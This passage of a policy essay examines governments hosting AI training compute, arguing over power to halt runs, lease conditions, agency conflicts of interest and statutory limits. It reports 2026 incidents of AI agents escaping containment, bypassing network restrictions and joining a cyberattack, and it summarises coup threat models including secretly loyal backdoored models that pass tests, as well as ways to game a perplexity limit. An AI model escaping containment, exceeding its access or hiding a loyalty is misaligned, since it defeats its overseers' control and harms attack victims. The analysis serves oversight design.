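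New figures from Anthropic strengthen the critics' case. Co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. The main duties in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill described earlier, start at 10²⁶ operations.

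Suppose a 1-gigawatt campus has 500,000 chips, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. The campus would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 2.3 days. A developer willing to wait 90 days would need only about 26 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the power of the smallest campus the Air Force wanted on its bases. A host could still stop a much larger run, but a run of 10²⁶ operations might end before officials decided how to respond.

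### Halting a dangerous training run

The argument for a power to halt training has five premises:

1. A model can become dangerous while its developer is still training or testing it.
2. The host can stop the computing at its site within hours.
3. The host will learn of the danger before most of the harm has happened.
4. The developer can't quickly continue the run somewhere else.
5. Stopping the run prevents harm even if copies of the model already exist.

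Events in 2026 gave much stronger support to the premise that models can be dangerous during training. In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools) broke out of a test environment. Hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Rules that apply when a company releases a model would have come too late. A host can act before release, and within hours if the lease lets it order the site operator to cut power to the chips.

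It is much less likely that the host would know in time. On September 20, a model that OpenAI was training got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI told the public five days after the incident. Australian authorities learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a government website in June.

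Metering the data center's power use would not have shown the host that the model was misbehaving. The host would need the developer's own alerts, and the developer would have to agree to share them.

If the host had those alerts, the failed shutdown would be a good reason to give the host a power switch. OpenAI presumably wanted the run to stop, but its software didn't stop it. A switch that neither the model nor the developer's software could reach would be useful even when the host and the developer agreed about the danger. But a developer could install such a switch without a government, and a careful developer probably would.

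The premise that the developer can't continue elsewhere is weak for most runs. A checkpoint with everything needed to resume training might be 100 terabytes. Copying it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about 2.2 hours, and many developers would already have a copy at another site. The developer would then need enough free chips there, which is difficult for a run that fills a gigawatt campus but easy for one that needs 26 megawatts.

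The weights alone are even smaller, and at an assumed 2 terabytes they would take under three minutes to copy over the same link. Anyone who stole them could run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train, and cutting the power at the original site would not stop that copy. But a halt would prevent further training there and limit how many agents could run at once. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, so a power cut could have made it much smaller if the host had controlled the chips they ran on.

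A sceptic could also say that developers already pause or delay training voluntarily. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in July and again in September. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). A host would make a difference mainly when a developer disagreed with it about the danger, and that developer would have the most reason to hide the problem or move the training run elsewhere.

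The best reply is that developers may want to stop but fear falling behind their competitors. Senior employees at several AI companies signed a statement in July describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). An order from the government hosting their compute would give managers an excuse to stop, but it wouldn't remove that pressure unless their competitors had to stop too.

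### Making safety a condition of a scarce site

Hosting might also improve safety without a halt:

1. AI developers need large sites with electricity sooner than private landowners can provide them.
2. A government that has such sites can impose conditions that developers would otherwise refuse.
3. The government will ask for better security and testing.
4. These conditions will reduce the danger from the models.

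Federal land does not yet look scarce enough to give the government much leverage by itself. Arnold Air Force Base attracted no proposals, and OpenAI's first buildings at Portsmouth may stand on private land. Developers need electricity more than land, so a federal site gives the government much leverage only if it comes with a grid connection or a power plant that is ready early.

In the earlier eviction example, a month on a campus that the developer depended on was worth $1.4 billion and cost $0.7 billion, for a net gain of $0.7 billion. By that estimate, opening six months earlier would gain the developer about $4.2 billion, so it should accept safety conditions that cost it less than that. If a private site could open just as soon, the developer would have no reason to accept any.

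A government in a hurry to host training compute may not ask developers for safety measures in return. Just after OpenAI's second pause, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that President Trump had responded to calls for a slowdown by saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. A government that offers land to win a race has a motive to drop any condition that delays the developers it hosts. If the race also makes sites scarce, the government's leverage will be greatest when it is least inclined to use it for safety.

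But a government in a hurry can still set some conditions. Guards and protection for model weights help keep China from stealing American models, so they help the United States compete as well as making AI safer. The Energy Department's strict terms on foreign influence at Oak Ridge suggest that even this administration will insist on security. The administration has shown less interest in using leases to find out whether a model would deceive its developers, and it dropped the testing condition it inherited.

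A future host could adopt a condition that one developer already accepts. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that provide for "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work within a company and have access much like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily, and a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. These evaluators would see experiments that an inspector walking through the data halls would miss. If a developer agreed to them in its hosting contracts, it could not dismiss them after an unwelcome finding without breaching those contracts.

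### A public check on private power

Even if no training run goes wrong, people may object to a private company deciding alone what to do with extremely capable AI. The argument for a public landlord as a check on such a company runs as follows:

1. AI may come to exceed human abilities in most fields.
2. Whoever controls such AI will have great power over other people.
3. Company executives do not answer to the public for how they use that power.
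4. A government landlord does, through elections, courts and the legislature.
5. The landlord's powers are strong enough to restrain the company.

Some of those executives share the concern. In August, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI and nobody else has a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In 2023, Altman and two colleagues argued that the limits on very powerful systems should be set democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

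The argument depends on the government answering to the public as a landlord, which is doubtful. Voters don't choose the officials who manage a base, and most of the lease terms for AI sites are unpublished. The Army lets a general or its director of real estate revoke a lease. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, without a vote in Congress. Such a check would replace one executive's judgment with one official's. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* lists governments, companies and individuals among those who should not hold concentrated power.

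Supporters can reply that a power to stop a company is safer than a power to direct it. An official who can only cut off the electricity can't make the chips train a model for their own purposes. Both the company and the official would have to allow a training run, which is a check even if neither is very democratic. This reply applies to a lease with a step-in right limited to halting. It is weaker where the host also takes computing as rent, as the Army plans to, because the host then gains AI capacity of its own.

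### The proposals for agreed limits

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began a public discussion about limiting AI by agreement. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI published scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

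Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that limits on how far AI surpasses people should change over time, and that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each one. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

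Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity alone would make a poor limit. Perplexity measures only the results of pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well and can make it much more capable without changing the score.

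According to Kaplan's figures in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a better pretraining score than OpenAI's o3, but Anthropic rates GPT-4.5's overall ability at 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on pretraining would therefore stop the weaker model first. It could also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models with unintended goals. Kaplan would also track a finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

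In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show how a company could cheat on such a limit. A model that never writes the letter Z could be very capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to text that contains a Z. Auditors would easily spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would keep discovering better training methods during the limit, so AI could advance very quickly once the limit ended. They still favor the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance.

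A host government could be that third party for training on its own sites, and it could add a penalty. Its involvement might also reduce the legal risk. In September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs stress in their complaint that no agency had compelled the slowdown. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. If each developer separately promised a host government to respect a limit, the promise would probably be easier to defend than an agreement between competitors.

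| Weakness of a voluntary limit | What a host could add | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks compliance | Auditors with access to the run, if the developer agrees to it in its contracts | Training at sites with other landlords |
| No penalty | A daily payment or a power cut | Developers that can afford to leave |
| Possible antitrust liability | A separate promise by each developer to the government | Liability if the developers also coordinate among themselves |
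| Companies can manipulate the score | Auditors who read the training code and data | Honest disputes about what counts as manipulation |
| Reinforcement learning escapes the limit | Tests of the finished model's abilities | No agreed measure of those abilities |
| Better methods accumulate during the limit | Limits on experiments at the site | Research on other computers |

The host could do little of this as an ordinary landlord. Perplexity is a number in the developer's software, so officials could not work it out from a meter or an electricity bill. They would need the developer's consent to an audit, as they would under a voluntary agreement, but here a developer that withdrew its consent could lose the site.

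### When a halt would help

A host can stop a determined developer only if it controls a very large share of the developer's computing. Suppose a training run uses half of the developer's computing, and the host controls 60% of the total. After a halt, the developer can use the remaining 40% to continue the run at four-fifths of its original speed, if it drops all its other work. If the host controlled 90%, the run could continue at a fifth of its original speed. A halt would still be expensive in both cases, because the developer would have to cut off its users to free the chips.

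For a run of 10²⁶ operations, even 60% would not be enough, because the developer in the earlier example would have nearly 700 megawatts elsewhere, about 26 times what it would need to finish it in 90 days. At Portsmouth, the federal plot might hold only one of seventeen buildings.

The developer would have to send serious alerts to the host automatically, without a manager approving each one. An outside evaluator could help judge them. Without this requirement, the host would probably learn about an incident when the public did.

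A clause that lets the host intervene would work better if it were triggered by an event both sides can recognise, such as a model reaching a network it was not allowed to use. A clause that applies when a model is "dangerous" invites a dispute in the middle of an emergency. The clause might give the developer one hour after an alert to stop the run, after which the host would have the power cut. On September 20, that would have ended the run about an hour and a half earlier. The benefit would have been small, since the known harm was some queries to a chatbot, but it could be much larger in an attack by hundreds of agents.

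A false alarm would be fairly cheap, since an idle hour at a 1-gigawatt campus costs about $1 million. The clause should also define when training can resume. In September, OpenAI said it would wait until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further against attack. The company itself decided when it had met those conditions, but a hosting contract could require an independent evaluator to agree.

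The host agency needs staff competent enough to tell a false alarm from a model that is really escaping, and to detect subtler manipulation of capability scores. The Army office that can revoke a data center's lease specialises in real estate, but the Energy Department runs some of the world's largest supercomputers. Its laboratories probably have engineers who understand big clusters, though fewer who specialise in frontier models.

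## The case that this leverage is dangerous, and ways to limit it

An official who can cut the power to a campus because a model has escaped can also threaten to cut it because the developer won't help with surveillance. The lease might not allow that, but a company with billions of dollars in the building may comply rather than risk a shutdown. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system for frontier AI, names three risks of its own plan that also apply to hosting: abuse by the state, capture by established companies, and developers moving to countries with fewer rules. As landlord, a government may also have its own reasons to keep a campus running when it should stop.

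### Threats against safeguards

The Pentagon threatened Anthropic even though it was not the company's landlord. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute argued that blacklisting Anthropic would show many other companies what the government was willing to do to change their products, and warned that other countries might copy the tactic. An agency with several developers on its land could send the same signal by evicting one of them.

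Broadcasting is a closer parallel to a lease, because American television and radio stations need a federal license to use the public airwaves. The R Street Institute reports that Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened to revoke licenses out of anger over coverage of the war with Iran and late-night hosts' remarks about President Trump. A station can't broadcast without its license, so its owners have reason to worry even if Carr never revokes one.

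Courts can protect a company that fights this kind of retaliation, as a California judge protected Anthropic, but not the people affected when a company gives in. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people who believed officials had pressed social media companies to delete their posts had no standing to sue. Platformer recounts that this was partly because they could not prove the pressure had led directly to the deletions. If a developer quietly dropped its ban on mass surveillance to keep its lease, the people under surveillance would probably have the same difficulty.

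### What a site would add to an AI-enabled coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) analyse the worst form of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. AI systems able to do their work would remove that protection, so a very small group might succeed, even in an established democracy. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

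- **Singular loyalty.** A leader openly replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI project builds models that pass every test but later act for that person.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have AI that is far better than everyone else's at tasks such as hacking, planning and weapons design, and use it to gain power.

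Control of a site would help with singular loyalty mainly by supplying computing power. By the earlier estimate, rent for the land at Fort Bliss might buy the Army 10 megawatts, a tiny share of the planned campus. That would power 5,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. If each chip could run ten copies of a model at once, which is a guess, the Army would have 50,000 AI workers available day and night.

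A leader would also need a model that would carry out illegal orders, and a land lease doesn't provide one. The developer's engineers would have to train a commercial model to stop refusing such orders, though the leader could pressure the company to have them do this by threatening eviction.

Hosting a developer's compute gives a government very little help in making a model secretly loyal to it. Someone would have to change the training data or code and hide the change from the developer's tests, and the host controls none of these. Guards could let a saboteur into the data center, but an employee of the developer would be much better placed to make the change and hide it.

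Control of a hosting site would help an official most by giving them exclusive access to AI. At a campus shared by military and commercial users, the official could cut power to the commercial machines and leave the military's running. Legislators, judges and journalists who relied on models there would lose them just as they were trying to organise resistance. This would work only if hosted sites supplied most of the country's AI, since people could otherwise switch to a model running elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and the same reasoning supports spreading data centers among several landlords.

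Their analysis also strengthens the case for a host that can shut down the chips but not use them. They worry that heads of AI companies, as well as politicians, could try to seize power, and a chief executive who tried to do so with the company's models would need the chips to keep running.

### An agency that promoted and policed the same industry

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the US Atomic Energy Commission three jobs: making nuclear weapons, encouraging private nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that officials wanted reactors quickly because they feared losing a technological race with the Soviet Union. The commission offered to do research for companies in its national laboratories and waived the charges on government-owned reactor fuel for seven years.

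In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor, a fast breeder, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside safety advisers reported that there was too little information to show that it could run there without endangering the public. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already accepted an invitation to the groundbreaking. On August 2 the commission approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company resolve the safety questions before it started the reactor. One commissioner admitted that the commission would not ordinarily have issued the permit, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program." The commission refused to give the advisers' report to Michigan's governor and offered it to Congress only in confidence.

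The reactor later received its operating license, and in October 1966 a blocked coolant channel partly melted two of its fuel assemblies. No abnormal radiation escaped from the plant.

The AEC faced a similar choice in 1970 and 1971, when it tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core 9 inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break that had drained the core. The commission tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress, because news of them could have slowed licensing and weakened support for the fast breeder. It had earlier moved money from safety research on existing reactors to the breeder program.

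The AEC has a fair defense. The test differed from a real reactor in size and design, and the staff took the results seriously enough to impose new limits that could force some plants to run at lower power. After 135 days of public hearings, the AEC made only small, though important, changes to those limits. Walker and Wellock credit it with 20 years of conscientious regulation. But its secrecy made people doubt its safety judgments, including the sound ones.

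Congress split the AEC in 1974, partly because it hoped a separate regulator would license plants faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975, and four years later about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. The split removed one motive for ignoring danger but did not give the regulator better knowledge of how reactors fail. It also did not guarantee that the regulator would stay independent. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* finds that recent reforms have made the NRC more efficient, but warns that further changes could undermine its independence.

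### The landlord's conflict of interest

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, was closer to a landlord. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes how its roughly 1,600 employees leased out offshore tracts, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated the drilling. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, by the head of a watchdog group, attributes the agency's creation to its predecessor's neglect of royalty collection. Time magazine put the agency's contribution to the Treasury at $13 billion a year, second only to the tax service's.

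In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. The national commission on the spill found that the federal agency regulating offshore drilling had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling," as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The interior secretary had already abolished the agency on June 18, 2010, according to the Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*.

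Cash rent would create a weaker motive at an AI campus, since even the high estimate for Fort Bliss, $83 million a year, is less than 1% of what the Minerals Management Service collected. A base's dependence on its tenant's computing and electricity matters more. That dependence would discourage an eviction more than a halt to the tenant's computing, because a commander could switch off the tenant's chips and keep the generators running for the base.

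At Portsmouth, the conflict could involve the government's AI testers. The Commerce Department, which runs the federal testing center, would also own part of the campus's gas plants under SB Energy's non-binding plan. If a bad test result led OpenAI to train less at the campus, the plants might sell less electricity.

The AEC's desire to win a race may be a better guide to AI than the oil agency's interest in revenue. Today's officials also want to stay ahead of a rival power, and some work for the Energy Department, which in 1977 absorbed the half of the AEC that promoted nuclear energy (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The department now offers land for AI at Oak Ridge, Paducah and other former AEC sites.

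### Developers with somewhere else to go

A host that uses its power harshly may drive away the companies it most needs to influence. Developers with cash and other sites can refuse federal land, as companies did at Arnold Air Force Base, while a smaller developer that can't find electricity elsewhere may have to accept it. The host would then have almost no leverage over the developers training the most capable models, even though its leverage over weaker ones would be strong.

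The risk of eviction could add more to an operator's borrowing costs than free government land saves. If an operator borrowed the full $14 billion for the fixed works of a 1-gigawatt campus, and lenders charged one percentage point more because the government might end the lease, the extra interest would be $140 million in the first year. Free land at Fort Bliss, a site meant for a campus three times as large, would save between $4 million and $83 million.

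Some evidence goes against this worry. Defense One reported that an Army call for ideas drew 200 proposals, though these covered manufacturing and other projects as well as data centers. Private sites may also become harder to find. In an August 2026 poll described by Cook, about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area, and opposition had grown sharply in four months.

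Moving abroad is harder still, so for now building on private land in the United States is more realistic. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing used to develop and run frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), so few other countries could host a large developer soon. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* warns that governments can withhold computing to influence other nations, and a foreign host could use the same threat against a developer that moved.

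### Favoured tenants

A government can also become too protective of the developers whose compute it hosts. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to "identify the interest of the public with that of the existing companies," a passage the R Street Institute quotes in its case against government stakes in AI companies. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares, and found it so protective of the airlines that he helped abolish it. The board had not let any new airline join the major carriers in the four decades after 1938.

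*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly warns that central control over access to computing could help established AI companies and suppress academic and open-source research. A host could favor a tenant by giving it the first large power connection or moving its turbine orders ahead of a rival's. The host might also hesitate to enforce safety or competition law against a company whose computers the military uses every day.

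The tenant can use this dependence to ask for more. General Electric was building a nuclear plant near Chicago in 1957 when it told Congress it would stop work unless the government helped to insure reactors against accidents. Congress agreed that year to pay for as much as $500 million of damage per accident, on top of the $60 million private insurers offered. The law also protected accident victims, but Walker and Wellock judge that its purpose was largely to promote the industry.

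Data centers on federal land provide too little computing today to shield any developer from competition. Hosting could even help new companies if an agency reserved space for them. The danger to competition would grow if one developer took most of the capacity at the government's largest site, as OpenAI plans to do at Portsmouth, and the government came to treat that developer's success as its own.

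### Limits that still allow a fast halt

A government hosting the compute must act quickly to stop a dangerous training run, but it rarely needs to remove a developer quickly. Limits on its power can therefore be loose for short halts and strict for anything permanent.

| Limit | Danger it mainly reduces | Cost in speed | Where a similar limit exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow written triggers | Threats against safeguards | None for a listed event | Nuclear reactor licenses |
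| Sign-off by a second agency | One official's grudge, or a landlord protecting its income | Months if required first, none if it follows a halt | Reviews of foreign investment |
| Notice to Congress | Secret pressure and favors | None for a halt, 30 days before an eviction | Large arms sales |
| Fast judicial review | Punishment of a developer for its views | None if it follows a halt | Emergency national security wiretaps |
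| Fixed termination payments | Eviction threats and the flight of investors | Time to find the money | Multiyear defense purchases |
| Independent inspector | The landlord's conflict of interest | Almost none if the inspector is on site | Nuclear plants and mines |
| Published leases | Favoured tenants | None | Offshore oil leases |

The license for an American nuclear reactor contains narrow triggers like the one suggested earlier for a model that reaches a forbidden network. It lists the safety equipment that has to work, and if a listed system fails and the operator can't repair it within a set time, the operator must normally shut the reactor down. Nobody can list every danger in a hosting contract in advance, so the host would also need a slower procedure for events the contract doesn't mention.

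A second agency could handle those. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which brings together several departments, can normally take up to 90 days to examine a foreign purchase of an American company, and the president then has 15 days to decide. A 90-day training run would be over by then. The host could instead halt the run at once and restore power after 72 hours unless the second agency agreed to extend the halt. A mistaken 72-hour halt would cost about $70 million at a 1-gigawatt campus. But both agencies answer to the president, so this limit gives little protection against a president who wants to abuse the leverage.

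Courts are more independent. In an emergency, the attorney general can start national security surveillance without a court order but must apply for one within seven days. Similarly, a developer could have the right to a hearing within seven days of a halt. Training would resume if the government failed to prove that a listed event had occurred. Congress would have to create this right, because the parties to a lease can't set a court's deadlines.

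Agencies can easily evade a requirement to notify Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty to keep its oversight committee "fully and currently informed," but it still held back a 1956 safety report and test results from 1971. An inspector outside the host agency should therefore send the notice, to members of both parties. The law could require 30 days' notice to Congress before the agency evicts a developer, as it does before many large arms sales. Presidents have sometimes skipped the wait for arms sales by declaring an emergency, so any emergency exception would need to be narrow.

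A fixed termination payment makes an eviction threat less believable. Suppose the government promised that, if it evicted the tenant, it would pay the remaining value of the fixed works, starting at $14 billion and falling evenly to zero over a 25-year lease. Eviction after five years would cost $11.2 billion, far more than an Army real estate office could spend without asking Congress. Multiyear defense contracts already set a maximum cancellation charge that falls as the work proceeds. The payment would mostly protect the operator and its lenders and do little for a developer that depended on the site. It should not apply to a short halt after a listed event, or officials might hesitate to stop a dangerous training run.

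One safeguard would be an independent inspector who works for neither the government host nor the developer. After Three Mile Island, the NRC decided to station at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant site. Federal mine inspectors can order people out of a mine immediately if they find an imminent danger, and the operator can appeal to a separate commission. In the 1970s, Congress moved these inspectors from the Interior Department, which promoted mining, to the Labor Department.

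Inspectors also need the expertise to understand what they see. Bob Graham, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, said the government's regulators had been "consistently outmatched" (KUNC, 2011). The commission recommended paying enough to attract top technical staff, but doing the same for AI inspectors would be very expensive.

Publishing the leases would let rivals and journalists see whether one tenant got better terms. The Interior Department already uses a public standard form for offshore oil leases. Agencies could redact details such as guard positions and the location of model weights. They should publish every amendment and waiver, since favors are more likely to appear there than in the original lease.

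These limits would be safer in a statute than in the lease alone, because a host that could pressure a tenant into removing a safeguard could also pressure it into signing away its right to a hearing. Agencies may resist such a law, but Congress has overcome agency resistance before. After the dispute over the Detroit reactor, Congress required public hearings on reactor applications and publication of the safety advisers' reports. The Atomic Energy Commission disliked both rules but accepted them because the same bill included the accident insurance it wanted. Congress could likewise attach limits on hosting to a bill that gives agencies more land or money for data centers.

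### An emergency and an abuse under the same rules

Suppose all seven limits apply to a 1-gigawatt campus. Monitoring software reports that a model in training has reached a forbidden network, and the developer fails to stop it within an hour. The inspector on site confirms the alert and orders the operator to cut power to the chips. A second agency reviews the decision within 72 hours, and a judge reviews it within seven days. If the judge finds that the alert was false, the developer will have lost about $163 million worth of computing. When an alert is real, the limits delay the shutdown by only the few minutes the inspector needs to check the alert.

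Suppose a cabinet secretary wants the same developer to drop its ban on mass surveillance. No listed event has occurred, so the host can't keep the power off for more than 72 hours without another agency's agreement, and a judge would soon ask the host for its evidence. To evict the developer without a breach, the secretary would have to warn Congress 30 days ahead and find $11.2 billion. The secretary could still cancel the developer's government contracts or try to use the Defense Production Act, because these limits restrict only the powers the government has as a landlord.
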